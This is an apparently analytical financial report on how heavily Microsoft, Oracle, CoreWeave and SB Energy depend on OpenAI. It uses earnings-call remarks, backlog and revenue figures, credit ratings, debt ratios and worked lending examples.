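### Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026

Microsoft has far more cash than Oracle, but its investors were asking similar questions by January 28, 2026, when it reported quarterly results. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, disclosed OpenAI's share of the RPO in her prepared remarks. Three of the analysts' questions were about whether Microsoft's spending would pay off (Microsoft, 2026).

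Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked why Microsoft's shares were falling in after-hours trading when earnings per share had grown 24%. He thought capex had risen faster than investors expected and Azure revenue perhaps a little more slowly. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that Azure revenue was a poor measure of the return on capex, because Microsoft also used new chips for its own products and research. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the chips installed in the previous two quarters.

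Moerdler asked about the gap between the six years over which Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers and the average duration of its RPO, which was only two and a half years. An investor could reasonably wonder who would pay for the servers in the remaining years. Hood said the average included many shorter software contracts, and that the contracts for AI chips were much longer. For some of its largest customers, Microsoft had sold the use of the chips for the chips' whole useful life, so she saw little risk that they would stand idle.

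That answers Moerdler's question but makes the customer's finances more important, because a contract that covers a chip's whole life protects the supplier only as long as the customer can pay. The Register's *Microsoft investors sweat cloud giant's OpenAI exposure* compared Microsoft to a landlord whose tenant has signed a lease but may not always have the rent.

Brent Thill of Jefferies then asked how durable OpenAI's part of the backlog was, telling Hood, "I think everyone's concerned about the exposure." Hood said she would have thought about the question "quite differently" and talked mainly about the other 55%, roughly $350 billion, which had grown 28% and came from customers across many products, industries and countries. Her only comments on OpenAI were that the partnership was great, that OpenAI was one of the most successful businesses ever built, and that Microsoft felt good about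 the contract.

The rest of Microsoft's backlog was also less diversified than it sounded. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Q2 strong, Azure growth of 39%, OpenAI is 45% of RPO* noted that Anthropic, which had committed in November to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, added to that part of the backlog. Fortune (2026) puts the non-OpenAI backlog at roughly $344 billion. Growth of 28% implies it was about $269 billion a year earlier. If the January figure included the whole Anthropic commitment, the backlog from all other customers grew from $269 billion to $314 billion, or 17%.

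Microsoft's total revenue grew at the same rate, so Hood was right that the ordinary business was healthy. But OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the RPO, and a shortage of investment in AI companies could hurt both at once.

### Whether OpenAI caused the fall in share prices

By mid-February 2026, some commentators thought the stock market had confirmed the dependence argument. Altman had offered on November 1, 2025, to find a buyer for a doubtful investor's shares. Benzinga's *OpenAI Backlog Shockwave* (2026) measured how far three suppliers' shares fell from the day before his offer to February 16, and described the falls as the market's verdict on his confidence. The Next Web made the same argument about Oracle, writing that investors doubted whether OpenAI could pay for the data centers.

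The table compares those falls with other shares over similar periods. American markets were closed on February 16, so Benzinga's final prices are probably from February 13. The wider market figures come from BNN Bloomberg (2026), and the software index figure comes from *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*.

| Shares | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −39% | October 31 to February 16 |
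| Microsoft | −22% | October 31 to February 16 |
| Broadcom | −12% | October 31 to February 16 |
| ServiceNow and AppLovin | More than −40% each | October 29 to February 5 |
| S&P 500 software and services index | −26% | October peak to early February |
| Technology sector | About −10% | Late October to February 6 |
| S&P 500 | Little changed | Late October to February 6 |

Microsoft fell slightly less than the software index, and Broadcom fell about as much as the technology sector, so neither fall needs a special explanation involving OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft and Oracle are large members of the software index, and their own losses pulled it down. But ServiceNow and AppLovin, which don't supply compute to OpenAI, both lost more than 40%.

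Investors sold software shares mainly because they feared that AI would replace the software. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reports that new automation tools from Anthropic triggered the February selling, and that January had already been a large software fund's worst month since 2008. Struta (2026) attributes the fall to coding tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This fear is nearly the opposite of the critics' concern, because investors sold on the assumption that AI products would succeed. The two fears are compatible only if AI succeeds but OpenAI loses to rivals such as Anthropic.

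Microsoft's worst day is the best evidence that OpenAI also contributed to the decline. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI’s debt, explained* that Microsoft's shares were down 12% by noon the day after the call, a loss of more than $440 billion. Her later figure of $360 billion implies a fall of about 10%. The shares must then have lost about another 14% on other days between October and February.

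Investors had learned three things at once: capex was up 66% to $37.5 billion, Azure growth had slowed slightly, and OpenAI's share of the RPO. It's impossible to tell from share prices how much each one mattered. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s AI Spend Is Starting To Spook Investors* emphasizes the spending, as Weiss did. Roytburg points out that investors forgave Meta's equally heavy spending, and concludes that they distrusted OpenAI. But Meta had just reported revenue growth of 24% and a better forecast than investors expected, which could explain the difference.

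Oracle's shares fell much further than the software index, so Oracle is the only one of the three suppliers whose loss needs further explanation. By early February its shares had lost more than half their value since September, according to Fortune (2026). A share that rises 36% and then halves ends about a third below its starting price. If investors had only stopped believing in the OpenAI contract, the shares would have returned to roughly their earlier price. Some of the extra loss probably came from the fall in software shares. The rest may reflect the contract's costs, because Oracle already had about $100 billion of debt and planned to raise more money, largely to build for OpenAI, which means that debt and OpenAI are hardly separate causes.

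The fall in Oracle's shares on February 2 is just as hard to interpret. They began to fall within minutes of the company's statement about OpenAI's funding, and closed down 2.8%. But the price of insuring Oracle's debt fell 17% that day, as Roytburg also reports, so lenders thought Oracle had become safer. Oracle planned to raise part of the new money by selling shares, which protects lenders but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The timing suggests that shareholders were worried about OpenAI, but the planned share sale also gave them a reason to sell.

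Better evidence of a discount for OpenAI's partners comes from before the software sell-off. Vlastelica (2025), in *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount*, described investors moving from companies linked to OpenAI to companies linked to Alphabet, whose Gemini models had impressed reviewers. According to a summary of the story, the OpenAI group had gained 74% in 2025 and the Alphabet group 146%. Investors preferred Alphabet's partners but had hardly abandoned OpenAI's. The summary also includes Broadcom among Alphabet's suppliers, so Broadcom is an odd choice for Benzinga's list, although it designs chips for OpenAI too.

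### What research on other industries has found

Economists have studied customer concentration for decades, mostly in manufacturing and other ordinary businesses. They have found both costs and benefits.

Panos Patatoukas, in *Customer-Base Concentration* (2012), found that American suppliers with more concentrated customers earned higher returns on their assets. After their concentration increased, they spent less on operating expenses per dollar of sales and used their assets more intensively. A supplier with a few large buyers needs fewer salespeople and can plan its production and stock around them. Cloud companies could benefit similarly by building a whole site to one tenant's design. Hood also said on the January call that Microsoft gets more efficient at running chips as they age, so the margin on a contract covering their whole life improves with time.

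Later work showed that this benefit takes time to appear. In *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle* (2016), Paul Irvine, Shawn Park and Çelim Yıldızhan found that concentration was associated with lower profits early in a relationship and higher profits once it matured. The supplier spends on serving the customer at the start, and those fixed costs can cause losses if the customer then buys less. Oracle's relationship with OpenAI is at this early stage, and the upfront costs are unusually large.

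Lenders and shareholders also demand more from suppliers that rely on a few large customers. Murillo Campello and Janet Gao found in *Customer Concentration and Loan Contract Terms* (2017) that banks charged these suppliers higher interest rates, imposed stricter conditions and lent for shorter periods. Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues found in *Customer Concentration Risk and the Cost of Equity Capital* (2016) that shareholders required higher returns from them, especially from those more likely to lose a major customer. In a 2008 study of bankruptcies, Michael Hertzel and colleagues found that suppliers' shares tend to fall when a customer fails.

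The findings about risk probably apply to OpenAI better than those about efficiency. A supplier that depends on one customer is typically a smaller company selling to a large, established buyer, such as a retail chain or carmaker, that is usually in a stronger financial position. OpenAI is financially weaker than Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle. The studies also mostly measure concentration in current sales, while OpenAI accounts for a much larger share of its suppliers' backlogs than of their revenue. Suppliers are therefore taking on the risk now, but any efficiency gains will come only once they deliver the capacity.

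### Whether investors are paid for the risk

Whether investors earn enough for the risk depends on the price they paid, so the answer has changed since September 2025. Oracle's shares traded at $261.92 on October 31, about 50% above Redburn's target of $175. By mid-February they had fallen to $160.14, below the target. If they had fallen only as much as the software index, which lost 26%, they would have traded at about $194. Redburn was therefore right that the shares were too expensive, although a software sell-off it had not predicted contributed to the fall.

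Prices for credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default, show a similar change. Insuring Oracle's debt cost about 3% of the insured amount per year on November 12, 2026, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Dividing the annual price by the share of the debt that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough annual probability of default. If lenders would lose 60%, a common assumption, that probability rose from under 1% to about 5%. Sellers of the insurance probably expect a lower chance of default than this, because their price also includes a profit for bearing the risk.

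Dubitsky argues that S&P and Moody's still rate Oracle far too highly. The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default supports part of that criticism, since Dubitsky describes it as typical of a company well below investment grade. At that price, a lender to Oracle earns about five times as much for taking on the risk of default as a year earlier. The weaker claim therefore fits investors who bought Oracle's shares or debt in the autumn of 2025 much better than those buying a year later.

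## The case that the danger lies with suppliers that borrowed to build

Microsoft and Oracle depend on OpenAI for similar shares of their contracted revenue, about 45% and roughly half, but their credit ratings are far apart. Microsoft has the top rating, AAA. Oracle has BBB-, which is nine steps lower and the last rating above "junk", or debt below investment grade (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). The size of Oracle's commitments doesn't explain the gap either. In August, Bawa counted fewer data center leases at Oracle than at Microsoft or Meta (2026, *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*).

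This comparison supports the view, between the optimists' and the critics', that an OpenAI contract is a modest risk for a supplier that can pay for the capacity itself and a severe one for a supplier that has to borrow. Moerdler, the Bernstein analyst, took roughly this position on November 9, 2026. He saw limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thought companies that mainly rent out compute could be more exposed if the shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand for leased capacity.

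In late 2025, Citi analysts compared the big three cloud suppliers and favored Amazon, writes Voloskovets. They expected OpenAI's major expenses to arrive in the second half of 2026. Voloskovets also cites Jefferies estimates of OpenAI's share of each supplier's backlog: 58% at Oracle, 39% at Microsoft and 16% at Amazon. Since then, Amazon's OpenAI contract has more than tripled. Microsoft's share has risen and Oracle's has probably fallen, so the two now have similar exposure to OpenAI, but they still differ in debt.

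No large supplier now funds its construction entirely from its own profits, and S&P Global Ratings projects that their cash flow won't recover until 2029. Amazon has more bonds outstanding than Oracle, whose $117 billion ranks second among non-financial companies in Bloomberg's index of US corporate bonds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*).

The suppliers differ in how much debt they have relative to their earnings. Lenders usually measure this by dividing debt by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, while the ratio was below 1 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Ranganathan in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*.

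### How a late payment threatens a loan

A supplier without enough cash to build signs a contract with OpenAI and then borrows against the rent it expects. Interest starts when the supplier draws on the loan, so it pays its lenders before OpenAI pays it anything.

The loan's repayment schedule is based on an expected opening date and level of rent. If the site opens late, or OpenAI pays late or pays less, the repayments stay the same. The supplier then has to cover the shortfall from its other income or borrow more, probably at a higher rate because lenders can see the shortfall. If it can do neither, it defaults. A late power connection can cause this even if OpenAI keeps to its contract.

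Suppose two suppliers each build a one-gigawatt site for $40 billion and rent it to OpenAI for $13 billion a year over five years, which is close to the price in the Oracle contract. Running the site costs each supplier $2 billion a year, whatever OpenAI pays. One supplier builds with its own cash, while the other puts in $4 billion and borrows $36 billion at 8%, repaid in five equal annual payments of $9 billion. The table shows how much cash each has left per year.

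| What happens in the year | Supplier with no debt | Supplier with $36 billion of debt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays in full | $11.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| OpenAI pays 15% less | $9.1 billion | About zero |
| OpenAI pays 30% less | $7.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| The site opens six months late | $4.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| OpenAI pays nothing | −$2.0 billion | −$11.0 billion |

If OpenAI paid 30% less for all five years, both suppliers would have made a bad investment. The supplier without debt would collect $35.5 billion on a site that cost $40 billion. It could absorb that loss, but the indebted supplier would have to find another $1.9 billion every year to avoid default.

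The example also shows why suppliers borrow. If OpenAI pays in full, the supplier without debt collects $55 billion over five years on the $40 billion it invested, while the indebted supplier collects about $10 billion on its $4 billion.

### Oracle's spending and funding

Oracle resembles the indebted supplier, except that it also has a large and profitable software business. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its operations brought in $32.0 billion. Its capex was $55.7 billion, above its $50 billion target, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). To cover the difference and its other needs, it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity (Oracle (2026)).

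Oracle has forecast capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Hilary Maxson, Oracle's new chief financial officer, put the net cash cost at about $70 billion, after $20 billion to $25 billion of customer prepayments and timing effects. S&P expects Oracle to spend nearly $42 billion more than its operations bring in that year.

Oracle's latest funding has come mostly from shareholders. It sold $20 billion of shares over the summer. In November it sold another $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Shareholders provided three-quarters of this $40 billion, whereas lenders had provided about 90% of the money Oracle raised in fiscal 2026.

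The financing was expensive. Oracle sold the November shares at $116, 11% below their last closing price, and the notes pay between 7% and 8.65% a year.

In late October, Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money in the capital markets for its fiscal 2027 to 2030 investment period, not counting refinancing and the summer share sale. The November sales reached that limit. Oracle expects customer prepayments, hardware supplied by customers and vendor credit to ease its cash needs from now on.

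S&P was less optimistic in July. It expected Oracle to need more capital over the next two to three years and not to have positive cash flow until fiscal 2029. Oracle has also changed such plans before. In June it did not expect to issue any more debt in calendar 2026, but it sold the $10 billion of notes less than five months later.

Oracle's largest commitment is its $260 billion of future data center leases, not its bonds. S&P's analyst Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that these leases run for 15 to 19 years, while Oracle's customer contracts last up to five. A five-year contract that starts with the lease would cover a quarter to a third of the lease's term. If the rent is spread evenly, Oracle would still owe $170 billion to $190 billion after its first customers' contracts end. Chang called the mismatch an "absolutely key risk". The risk would remain even if OpenAI paid every bill under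 its current contract, because OpenAI might not renew.

The leases also help explain why estimates of Oracle's debt burden differ so much. Chang calculated that debt was 3.6 times EBITDA in May, below the 4.3 implied by Oracle's reported figures. Dubitsky, the critic who thinks Oracle's ratings are far too high, arrives at 9.3 and points to some $300 billion of lease and equipment commitments. Counting leases that have not started overstates Oracle's burden, because the revenue from those sites isn't in its earnings yet, but ignoring them understates it. EBITDA is also a weak measure here because it leaves out depreciation, which is one of a cloud company's main costs because its chips wear out or become obsolete.

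### What rating agencies and lenders say about OpenAI

S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026, and admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required" for the AI business. According to PPC Land, S&P thinks OpenAI can meet its obligations only if the AI boom continues and its models stay among the best. If OpenAI could not pay, the agency reasons, Oracle might be unable to leave its leases or have to rent the data centers to others on worse terms. S&P also tracks OpenAI's commitments to other data center operators and chip makers as a guide to OpenAI's prospects.

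According to The Decoder, S&P thinks that even the balance sheets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would suffer seriously if OpenAI failed, though it considers these companies safer than Oracle.

Oracle has little room before another downgrade. S&P could cut the rating if it expects debt to stay above 4.5 times EBITDA, and Chang forecasts a peak of 4.4. If earnings were about 2% lower than he expects, the ratio would reach 4.5. The OpenAI contract averages $60 billion a year, about twice Oracle's EBITDA in fiscal 2026, so even a small shortfall in OpenAI's payments could matter once the contract reaches full size. S&P would probably tolerate a brief breach, because its condition is that the ratio stays above 4.5.

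Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle Baa2 and BBB respectively, each one step above S&P's rating, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市* (2026). Moody's confirmed its rating on November 2 but kept a negative outlook, which means a downgrade is more likely than an upgrade (东方财富网, *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*, 2026). In February, Moody's had written that no other large cloud company was as indebted as Oracle at the start of this construction phase. Fitch said the same month that it could act if Oracle's debt stayed above 3.5 times EBITDA, or above 4 times with rents included.

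Some critics think the rating agencies are still too generous. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) accepts that a company may need time to prove its business model but argues that S&P's figures justify a lower rating. S&P gives Oracle credit for intending to stay investment grade, and the share sales since July support that judgment.

A downgrade to junk would cost Oracle money. Ranganathan reports that the interest on a $10 billion credit line depends on Oracle's rating, as does the funding of a Michigan data center project that issued $14 billion of debt. Oracle has told investors that a downgrade could also affect the terms of its data center leases. Lower income from OpenAI could lead to a downgrade, which would raise Oracle's costs when it had less money to pay them.

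Oracle warned in its annual report that some customers may be highly indebted and might default or choose not to renew, leaving it with expensive capacity that would be hard to rent out again or convert (卜, 2026, *甲骨文的AI焦虑*). Oracle did not name the customers, but Bloomberg's analysts took the warning to refer mainly to OpenAI. Companies list many unlikely risks in such reports, though Oracle's description was unusually detailed.

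Lenders' actions are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the investment firm Blue Owl had refused to fund a $10 billion Oracle data center intended for OpenAI because of Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt had nothing to do with the decision. Dubitsky notes that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. A lender that sold at that price lost about a tenth of its money, though part of the loss may reflect higher interest rates across the market.

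In early August, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost 2.15% of the insured amount a year, compared with about 0.8% for its peers. The gap is better evidence than the price of any one loan, because worries about AI in general would raise the peers' insurance costs too. It still doesn't separate the risk that OpenAI fails to pay from the risk that Oracle builds late or over budget.

Bondholders have reason to worry sooner than shareholders because they receive the same interest however well Oracle's bet succeeds, but can lose heavily if it fails. Brad Briner, who chairs the authority that invests North Carolina's public pension money, told Reuters, "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside."

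### CoreWeave's two costs of borrowing

CoreWeave is smaller than Oracle, and its debt is much larger relative to its business. Its filings show total debt of about $35.1 billion at the end of June 2026. About $31.4 billion of this was "recourse" debt, which lets lenders claim against the company itself if the assets behind a loan don't cover it.

| | Oracle | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $129.5 billion (May 2026) | $35.1 billion (June 2026) |
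| Revenue in the last full year | $67.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Debt divided by revenue | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Net profit or loss | $17.0 billion profit | $1.2 billion loss |
| Recent cost of unsecured borrowing | 7% to 8.65% | 15% to 16% |

The table makes CoreWeave look somewhat worse than it is, because the company's revenue is growing very fast. Revenue reached $2.08 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace it would be $8.3 billion a year, which lowers CoreWeave's ratio of debt to revenue to about 4.

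CoreWeave's operating loss in 2025 was only $46 million, so almost all of its $1.2 billion net loss came from non-operating costs, chiefly interest. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of the company's debt carries an interest rate of around 7%. On $35.1 billion of debt, that is roughly $2.4 billion a year, or more than 25% of annual revenue at the first quarter's pace.

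Rike and Buchanan attribute the 7% rate to CoreWeave's customers, most of which have top credit ratings. In March 2026, for example, CoreWeave raised $8.5 billion against contracts with Meta, so the lenders depend largely on Meta's ability to pay. No particular contract backs CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, and buyers of those bonds now want 15% to 16%.

In the worked example above, raising the interest rate from 8% to 15% increases the indebted supplier's annual debt payment from $9.0 billion to $10.7 billion. Even if OpenAI paid in full and on time, the supplier would keep only about $0.3 billion a year.

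This matters for CoreWeave's OpenAI contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion, because OpenAI is not a highly rated customer. Lenders will probably charge more for a loan backed by OpenAI's promise to pay than for one backed by Meta's. Moerdler's warning about expensive financing therefore applies most directly to capacity CoreWeave has yet to build, and less to sites where a customer such as Meta already backs the loan.

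### SB Energy

SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, is building data centers for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, and nearly all of its expected revenue is still to come. In an amended registration statement filed on September 21, 2026, it reported a backlog of about $439 billion and 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the backlog is 2,057 times that year's revenue.

SB Energy expects to recognize only about $1 billion of its $439 billion backlog within 24 months. That would still be a large increase on 2025, but it leaves more than 99% of the backlog for later years. In the same filing, SB Energy calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". The backlog is therefore a much weaker measure than RPO and shouldn't be added to figures such as Oracle's.

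Investors have been reluctant to pay for revenue that distant. The financial news service IFR reported on September 25 that SB Energy had postponed its share offering. The company wanted a valuation of $50 billion, and investors had indicated they would pay less. A developer that can't sell shares on acceptable terms has to borrow more, find another investor or build more slowly. But a disagreement over price doesn't mean investors expect OpenAI to default.

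A huge ratio of backlog to revenue is also normal for a developer that has signed contracts but delivered little. Nscale, a British data center company, has contracts worth 3,133 times its 2025 revenue, and its two largest customers are Anthropic and Microsoft. SB Energy's position is riskier because its owner, SoftBank, is also a large shareholder in OpenAI and has borrowed against those shares. If OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank's OpenAI shares would lose value just as SB Energy needed support.

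### Prepayments, customers' own chips and take-or-pay contracts

Suppliers have two main replies to this argument. Oracle replies that its customers now provide much of the capital, some by paying for chips in advance and others by buying the chips themselves and having Oracle install and run them. In June, Oracle said such prepayments and customer-supplied hardware had reached $75 billion, slightly more than Oracle itself expects to spend on capex in fiscal 2027. By September it had signed another $30 billion of AI contracts that it said required no additional fundraising (Oracle).

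If OpenAI supplied the computing equipment in the worked example, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost, the indebted supplier would borrow about $12 billion instead of $36 billion. It would charge less rent and earn less profit, but a missed payment would do far less damage. S&P counted the prepayments in Oracle's favor even though it cut the company's rating.

It is less clear how much the prepayments reduce the risk from OpenAI in particular. Oracle reported that they accounted for most of the growth in its RPO between December 2025 and May 2026. But OpenAI signed its $300 billion contract earlier in 2025, so the new terms probably apply mostly to other contracts or customers. If OpenAI did prepay, it would have to raise the money earlier. Dubitsky writes that OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating", because Oracle can borrow more cheaply than OpenAI could.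 OpenAI may have chosen Oracle partly for that benefit, which prepayment would end.

Take-or-pay contracts give suppliers and their lenders much less protection when the customer's ability to pay depends on demand for AI. Those who disagree also reply that the contracts support the loans, because a fall in demand would hurt the customer before it hurt the supplier or its lenders. Lenders accept this argument when the customer is strong, as CoreWeave's 7% loans show. But if demand fell far enough for OpenAI to leave chips idle, its revenue would probably be falling too, and investors would be less willing to cover the difference.

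## How much of cloud providers' revenue comes from OpenAI

If OpenAI failed, a cloud provider that depends on it would immediately lose much of the money OpenAI owes for services it has already used. The provider's current revenue from OpenAI is a measure of the income it would lose over the following year. Its backlog from OpenAI measures the future business it would lose, and with that business would go the reason for building some of its data centers.

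Microsoft has published figures on its business with OpenAI. OpenAI accounts for a much smaller share of Microsoft's revenue than of its backlog, but the revenue share is growing quickly. For Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, most of the numbers must be estimated from contract sizes.

### Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). That was 7.3% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's next quarterly filing showed $10 billion from OpenAI for July to September alone. OpenAI's share had risen to about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, which was $92.3 billion that quarter (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1* results).

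OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion for Microsoft in fiscal 2026, more than Xbox ($21.8 billion) or LinkedIn ($19.8 billion). Only two product lines in Microsoft's annual report were larger: server and cloud products, which presumably include most of the OpenAI money, and Microsoft 365 for businesses.

The annual and quarterly figures also imply that revenue from OpenAI grew by roughly 24% a quarter, assuming a constant growth rate. On that assumption, it rose from $4.3 billion in July to September 2025 to $8.1 billion in April to June 2026 and $10 billion the following quarter.

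On that estimate, OpenAI accounts for a much larger share of Microsoft's growth than of its revenue. Microsoft's total revenue in the September quarter was 19%, or about $14.7 billion, higher than a year earlier. OpenAI would have supplied $5.7 billion of that increase, or 39%. Even if Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI had stayed at $6 billion a quarter throughout fiscal 2026, the later jump to $10 billion would explain more than 25% of the growth. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have grown by 12% to 15%. Because investors pay for expected growth, losing OpenAI could reduce Microsoft's share price by more than 11%, which is OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue.

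The $10 billion combines OpenAI's rent for computing capacity on Azure with its revenue-sharing payments, which give Microsoft a cut of OpenAI's sales. The annual report includes both in the $24.1 billion but does not break down how much each contributed.

Microsoft receives both rent for computing and a share of sales from OpenAI. If OpenAI moved work from Azure to Oracle or Amazon, Microsoft's rental income would fall, but OpenAI would still owe it a share of sales. Microsoft also has to buy chips and build data centers to earn the rent, while the revenue-sharing payments require little further spending.

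Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). OpenAI therefore accounted for at most about 30% of it. If a fifth of the $10 billion was revenue sharing, OpenAI's Azure rent was $8 billion, or 24% of Azure's revenue.

In *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, Corden (2026) relays a higher estimate, that around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. If the estimate is based on the $24.1 billion, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $34 billion, of which about $10 billion came from other customers. However, "AI revenue" has no standard accounting definition, so a company can count more or fewer products as AI. The 70% also doesn't show how much Microsoft as a whole depends on OpenAI, since most of its revenue comes from products older than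 its AI business.

Microsoft publishes its revenue from OpenAI because it owns about a quarter of the company, which makes OpenAI a "related party" under American accounting rules. A provider without such a stake could keep the same amount of OpenAI revenue private.

### What OpenAI owes Microsoft

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026. By the end of September it owed $7.2 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). This article is a weaker source than the annual report because dasTECHNO, a German news site, labels it as AI-assisted and takes details of the quarterly filing from TechCrunch. Its other figures match Microsoft's own results.

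Unpaid bills can rise because a customer is paying late or because it is buying more, so the usual test is to compare them with sales. OpenAI's debt to Microsoft rose 20% between June and September, while the steady-growth estimate above has Microsoft's sales to OpenAI rising 24%. The debt was equal to about 68 days of sales in June and 66 days in September, so there is no sign that OpenAI was falling behind on its payments.

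Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. The 66 days are slightly above that range, but Microsoft can record money as owed before it sends the invoice, which adds to the total. Sales were probably also higher in September than in July, so more of the quarter's revenue was recent.

Microsoft could afford to lose the entire $7.2 billion, which was about 16% of its $45.9 billion operating income in the September quarter. A provider can limit its losses on unpaid bills by cutting off a customer that stops paying, but it can't easily cancel a data center it has already built for that customer.

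### Microsoft's backlog

Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation (RPO), which excludes its consumer business, was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Three months later it was $625 billion, of which about 45%, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Microsoft's bookings, or newly signed business, had grown 230%. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* attributes this growth to large contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

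The $281 billion is larger than the $250 billion that OpenAI promised in October 2025 to spend on Azure, probably because of earlier contracts. Total commercial backlog (RPO) was $298 billion at the end of 2024. The growth rate Hood gave in January implies that about $269 billion of that came from other customers, which leaves about $29 billion from OpenAI. Adding the October commitment gives $279 billion, close to the reported amount.

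OpenAI's share of the backlog rose from roughly 10% to 45% within a year, almost entirely because of one contract. The October 2026 results list a new total backlog of $677 billion but don't include a figure for OpenAI's share.

The new share can be estimated by starting with the $281 billion and subtracting what Microsoft has since delivered. On the steady-growth estimate, OpenAI brought Microsoft about $25 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If all of that came out of the backlog, about $257 billion remains, or 38% of the total. But revenue-sharing payments depend on OpenAI's future sales and probably were never in the backlog, so less than $25 billion may have come out. If nothing had come out, the share would be 42%.

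| End of | Commercial RPO | OpenAI's part | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $298 billion | About $29 billion (estimate) | About 10% |
| September 2025 | $392 billion | — | — |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | About $281 billion | About 45% |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | $257 billion to $281 billion (estimate) | 38% to 42% |

The September 2026 range assumes that OpenAI signed no large new Azure contract in 2026 and that Microsoft did not reduce the old one. A new contract would raise OpenAI's share. If the range is right, the backlog from other customers grew by 15% to 22% in nine months, and some of that growth could come from Anthropic.

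Microsoft's total backlog has also nearly stopped growing. It was $627 billion at the end of March, $678 billion at the end of June and $677 billion at the end of September. Microsoft still reported growth of 73% over the year to September, but $233 billion of the $285 billion increase came in the quarter when OpenAI made its commitment. If the total stays at $677 billion until the end of December 2026, annual growth will drop to 8%, because the year-earlier figure will then include that commitment.

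Much of OpenAI's share of the backlog is due in later years. Microsoft expected to recognize about 30% of its June backlog, or $203 billion, as revenue within 12 months. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would account for $40 billion of that, or about 20%. If revenue from OpenAI kept growing 24% a quarter, it would account for about $57 billion, or 28%. Both estimates are well below OpenAI's 45% share of the whole backlog, even though they are on the high side because they include revenue sharing. Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI over the next year is therefore perhaps half what the 45% figure suggests, but its exposure in 2029 is greater.

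RPO also depends on management's judgment. Microsoft's annual report says the estimate can involve assessing the "potential renegotiation of commitments". In principle, Microsoft should already have excluded any part of the OpenAI contract that it expected to renegotiate away. Outsiders can't check that judgment because the full contract is not public.

### Oracle

*Oracle's stock moves higher on surging cloud infrastructure revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle's backlog of contracted revenue, or remaining performance obligations (RPO), was $664 billion at the end of August 2026, and that almost half came from a single contract with OpenAI. That backlog is almost ten times Oracle's fiscal 2026 revenue of $67.4 billion. Microsoft's backlog in June was about twice its annual revenue, so a similar share of backlog is much larger relative to revenue at Oracle.

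Dividing the contract's reported value of $300 billion by Oracle's RPO on four dates gives a rough history of OpenAI's share.

| End of | Oracle's RPO | OpenAI's share if its contract counts for $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | 66% |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | 57% |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | 47% |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | 45% |

OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog, one measure of Oracle's dependence on the company, fell by about 20 percentage points in a year because Oracle's other business grew. Excluding OpenAI's $300 billion contract, the backlog rose from $155 billion to $364 billion.

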